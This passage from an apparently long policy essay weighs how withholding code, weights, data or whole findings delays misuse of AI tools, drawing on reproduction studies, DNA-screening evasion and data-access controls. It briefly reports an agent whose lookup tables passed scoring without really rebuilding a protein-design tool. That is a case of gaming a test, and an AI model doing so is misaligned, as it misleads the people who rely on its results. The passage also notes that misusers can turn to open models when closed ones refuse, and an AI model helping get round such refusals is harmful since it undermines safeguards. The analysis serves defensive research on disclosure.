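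For small skilled groups, the best comparison is between EleutherAI and Meta, which both wanted to copy the same model. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI about four times as long as it delayed Meta. The comparison is rough, because his ranges overlap and most of EleutherAI's contributors worked on the project part-time. But it is consistent with Shevlane and Dafoe's expectation that code matters more to less capable groups.

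The size of the system mattered even more. Two students with donated computing and another group's code matched GPT-2 on most tests, but EleutherAI, also with donated computing, couldn't match GPT-3. A small group might quickly rebuild a small but dangerous tool, yet be unable to copy a large language model even if its developers had published almost everything about it.

A novice who can run code but not write it has traditionally had to wait for someone else to rebuild the system and release it, so the delay also depends on the rebuilder's decision about whether and when to publish. Since Meta restricted access to OPT-175B's weights, a novice would probably have had to wait for BLOOM, which anyone could download later in 2022.

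Even then, running the model took skill. Cottier estimated that generating 150 million words in a day with BLOOM would cost $240 in computing, but would need someone like a top computer-science graduate who was trained in language models and had three months to work on it. Buying the same amount of text from OpenAI's service would cost $4,000 and take almost no skill. For a novice in 2022, the easiest way to use such a model was therefore a service whose owner could monitor and refuse requests. No study has timed novices trying to rebuild a withheld system, so estimates of their delay are largely guesswork.

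### What coding agents change

Coding agents mainly shorten implementation and tuning. A small skilled group can now pay about $19 for an agent's attempt to reconstruct a tool like ProteinMPNN, and use the group's own knowledge to choose the data and check the result. The group's delay would then depend mostly on when it decides to try and whether it can get the data. Agents don't remove the computing costs of large models.

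A novice may gain more, because an agent can write code that the novice could not write. But ReproBAIT doesn't show that this is enough. Muthupandiyan and colleagues tested agents working alone, after specialists had chosen the tools, the data and the measure of success. A novice would have to make these choices or trust the agent to make them.

Novices would also find it hard to recognize failure. A novice who saw only the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol's lookup tables, for example, would probably have thought the agent had rebuilt RFdiffusion3. Agents may therefore bring novices close to skilled groups in producing code well before they do so in judging whether the code works. To measure this, researchers would have to give novices and specialists the same agent and incomplete description, and compare how long each group took to get a tool that passed independent checks.

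A misuser also needs an agent that will accept the task. If the best closed models refuse, as Claude Fable 5 did in ReproBAIT, the misuser can use a weaker open model now or wait for an open model to match the closed ones. That wait would be roughly four to seven months if open models trail closed ones in rebuilding AI tools by about as much as they do in general ability and computer security. AISI describes the gap in computer security as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

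## If delay is the aim, what is worth withholding?

Authors can choose what to leave out, and each omission slows different people, but they can't control how long a reconstruction will take. The table compares the main choices. Most of the evidence comes from commercial secrets or unfinished publications, so the table is more reliable for skilled rivals than for malicious groups.

| Choice | Whom it slows | What it costs |
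|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Only people who lack the computing power, equipment or skill to use it | Attackers can start as soon as defenders do |
| Leave out the code but describe the method in full | Mainly small teams and people who can't program; specialists had rebuilt versions of AlphaFold3 in four to six months | Readers can't easily check the result |
| Leave out the weights | Anyone who can't afford to train the model | Outsiders can't examine the model or adapt it for defence |
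| Leave out settings and failed attempts | Anyone who trains a copy, especially if each run is expensive | Honest teams waste computing power and may wrongly blame the method |
| Restrict the data | Anyone who can't collect or measure it again | Researchers have to apply and wait |
| Publish only the claim | Everyone except groups that were nearly there already | Readers can neither check the claim nor build on it |
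| Say nothing for a time | Everyone, including people who would never have thought of trying | Most defenders can't prepare, and someone else may publish first |

Withholding the weights is the simplest choice, and for GPT-3 it kept the public waiting about two years for a comparable model. For a small tool, withholding them achieves very little if the data is public, because others can train a replacement cheaply.

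Failed attempts are easy to overlook when deciding what to withhold. DeepSeek reported that tree search and process rewards hadn't worked for it, which could save a rival months of work. Few readers would have noticed if the company had left this out. Nobody has measured how much such an omission delays a rival.

Published scores can help copiers even when the settings are withheld. The DAPO team and the successful agents in RECLAIM used them to check their own versions. Withholding the scores too would slow copiers further, but it would also remove much of the evidence that the method works.

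### What attackers and defenders gain

The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with it. Shevlane and Dafoe give a framework for judging whether publishing a piece of research would increase or reduce its misuse. Attackers gain most when they can apply the research but couldn't have discovered it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders also gain if the research tells them something new that they can use. How much they gain also depends on how many more people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

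Software flaws favour defenders in most of these respects. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing the locks building by building. Nuclear engineering is their most extreme example, because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help a neighbouring country build a better shelter.

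In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI research is often more like research on locks than research on software flaws. AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits habits that are useful and hard to change. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. A company can't easily stop its staff from recognizing colleagues by voice, and software that detected fakes might have to monitor ordinary calls and would sometimes flag real ones. They tentatively concluded that publication harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases, but they reasoned from the field's general properties and didn't count cases.

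Authors sometimes say that withholding is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every group could justify publishing by pointing to the others. But a lone author's delay still ends when another group publishes, and the Grover team's code became the basis for OpenGPT-2.

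### The framework applied to DNA screening

The Microsoft project, in which researchers found that AI-redesigned proteins could get past DNA-synthesis companies' screening software, shows how the framework works in practice.

The framework's first question about attackers is whether they would have found the idea anyway. According to Microsoft, the project began in late 2023 as a case study for a workshop, so other people who knew the field could have had the same idea. The second question is whether attackers could have used the knowledge. They would still have needed laboratory skills that they could not get from a paper. Early publication would therefore have helped mainly people who had those skills but had never thought of the idea.

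On the defenders' side, the companies apparently didn't know about the problem, so the news was valuable to them. The researchers could tell them directly, and developers could respond effectively by updating the screening software. Microsoft says the patches make screening significantly more resilient and that companies around the world have adopted them.

Before the companies installed the patches, publication would have helped attackers but added little for the most important defenders, who already knew. Afterwards, the news was less useful to attackers and could prompt other researchers to look for remaining weaknesses. The detailed data and code were still a risk because both sides could use them, a property Shevlane and Dafoe call transferability. The framework therefore favours roughly what the group did when it kept quiet until the patches were in place, then published the finding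 and controlled access to the details.

This case was unusually easy because it involved a small number of defenders and had a software fix. A voice generator would be much harder, because it has no equivalent patch and anyone with a telephone is a potential victim.

### Can readers check a result without its code?

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the benefits of publication unrelated to security, such as faster scientific progress. A 2020 dispute in *Nature* shows what readers can lose. Google researchers had published a system for detecting breast cancer in X-ray images, which they said outperformed radiologists in some settings. They didn't release the training code, saying it depended too heavily on the company's internal tools and hardware.

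Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, objected that this undermined the paper's scientific value and called the paper a "promotion of a closed technology". They listed 16 settings for the system's three networks and found that the paper omitted eight and left another unclear. The paper also left out how the researchers had randomly altered the training images, which can considerably affect performance. Haibe-Kains and colleagues warned that doctors might start unjustified or even harmful clinical trials based on results nobody could check.

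Scott McKinney and six colleagues at Google replied in the same issue. They thanked their critics for noticing the missing settings and supplied those settings in an addendum. They said that most of the system built on code Google had already released, and that the rest mainly moved data and ran the company's computers. Academics could apply for the larger dataset, which was British, but the American one wasn't Google's to share.

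The Google researchers refused to release the trained model. They argued that regulators would probably class it as a medical device and that people might misuse it without proper oversight. They also said the weights might reveal something about the patients whose images Google had used. Their reasons were partly commercial, as they added that medical technology has to remain a sustainable business.

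A skilled team could test whether the general method works without Google's code, by building its own version from the description and running it on the British images. The team would need Google's model or its predictions to check whether that model achieved the published scores. Haibe-Kains and colleagues suggested that authors who can't share their data should at least release the predictions and the correct answers. The Google reply doesn't address this suggestion.

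*Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), a paper on lung-cancer screening, similarly withholds its patented code but releases the model's predictions and the software that evaluates them. Readers can recalculate the published results, but they can't test the model on new patients. Authors who withhold a method for fear of misuse could do the same if the predictions were harmless. But the outputs of a model that designs toxic molecules may be more dangerous than its code.

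Medical AI papers still often appear without code. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* reviewed 371 studies and found that only 17.5 per cent shared any code, even on request. A few more omissions for safety would add little to the overall problem but would matter a great deal to anyone trying to build a defence on one of the affected results.

### Giving approved researchers access

The non-profit holds the data and code from the Microsoft project and releases them to approved researchers under agreements that include non-disclosure terms. Microsoft has given it an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The rules also allow material to be declassified once the risk subsides, and another trusted organization to take over if the non-profit closes. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse such an arrangement.

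The group used it again in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), withholding the supplementary data as a potential information hazard and directing researchers to the same non-profit. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiered access to the tools themselves, which would also let the tools' owners oversee their use.

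Even with tiered access, honest researchers have to wait for a decision. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how committees at the US National Institutes of Health screen requests for human genetic data to protect privacy. The committees can take months to decide, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Most readers also have to trust the few who get access, because non-disclosure terms presumably limit what those researchers can report.

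### Controlling data instead of methods

Coding agents can cheaply replace missing code, but they can't take laboratory measurements by themselves. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose controls on a narrow part of the data used to train biological models. Producing such data takes money and expertise, while computing power and programming help are increasingly easy to get. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on the risks of early genetic engineering.

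The proposal sorts pathogen data into five levels by how much the data would probably add to a model's dangerous abilities. The lowest level contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. As the levels rise, the controls would go from logging what users do, to requiring proof of their identity, to requiring approval of the intended use.

Researchers would use data at the top two levels inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system to which they bring their programs. They could take out only results that had passed a check, and could not take out the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. Such systems already work for medical records, though not for training very large models. Because they are expensive, Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund one that small laboratories could use. Bloomfield and colleagues would also guarantee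 researchers prompt decisions and independent appeals, and lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

If the controls worked, developers might be able to publish more of their methods and weights, since someone who wanted to misuse a model would still lack the data to adapt it. But the rules would cover only new data, so they wouldn't affect anything already public. Bloomfield and colleagues also say the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

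It is also uncertain whether a model needs sensitive data to gain the corresponding ability. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two models that did worse on virus-related tasks after their developers left virus data out of training. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, reports that excluding sensitive data doesn't reliably remove a capability. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise their levels if models could learn enough from less sensitive data.

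### Redaction or silence

Critics object that redacting a paper draws attention to a danger but hides too little to stop anyone. Some of the earlier cases support them. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 led people on internet forums to discuss misusing it, and Halvar Flake came close to guessing Kaminsky's DNS flaw within 13 days.

Defenders of redaction rightly reply that even a few months can matter while somebody is preparing a defence. But the best examples involve silence rather than redaction, as in the DNA-screening project. Similarly, the makers of DNS software had a little over three months between their secret meeting and Kaminsky's announcement. Redacting the announcement gained at most 13 days, and only for installing a patch that already existed.

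An example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. Suppose defenders need 10 months to prepare and install a defence once they know of the danger. Attackers need 3 months with the full details or 8 with only the claim, and they won't start without one or the other.

| What the authors do | Attackers ready | Defence ready | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | Month 3 | Month 10 | 7 months |
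| Announce the claim and withhold the details | Month 8 | Month 10 | 2 months |
| Tell only the defenders, then publish everything in month 10 | Month 13 | Month 10 | None |

Redaction avoids five of the seven months of exposure, while silence avoids all seven. Redaction would also leave no exposure if a public announcement attracted enough help to finish the defence in seven months. If nobody can build a defence, redaction only postpones the harm by five months.

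Silence could also fail if another group made the same discovery and published everything in month 4, because attackers would then be ready in month 7, three months before the defence. The authors might worry about losing credit to that group, but they could protect their claim with a cryptographic commitment like the ones Anthropic published for software flaws, as long as they didn't describe the discovery alongside it.

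Authors can keep a danger quiet only if the people who need to prepare for it are few enough to tell in confidence. Companies that screen DNA orders or make DNS software are few enough, but the possible victims of voice fraud aren't. To warn those victims, authors have to announce the danger publicly, and withholding the details is then one of the few ways left to slow an attacker.
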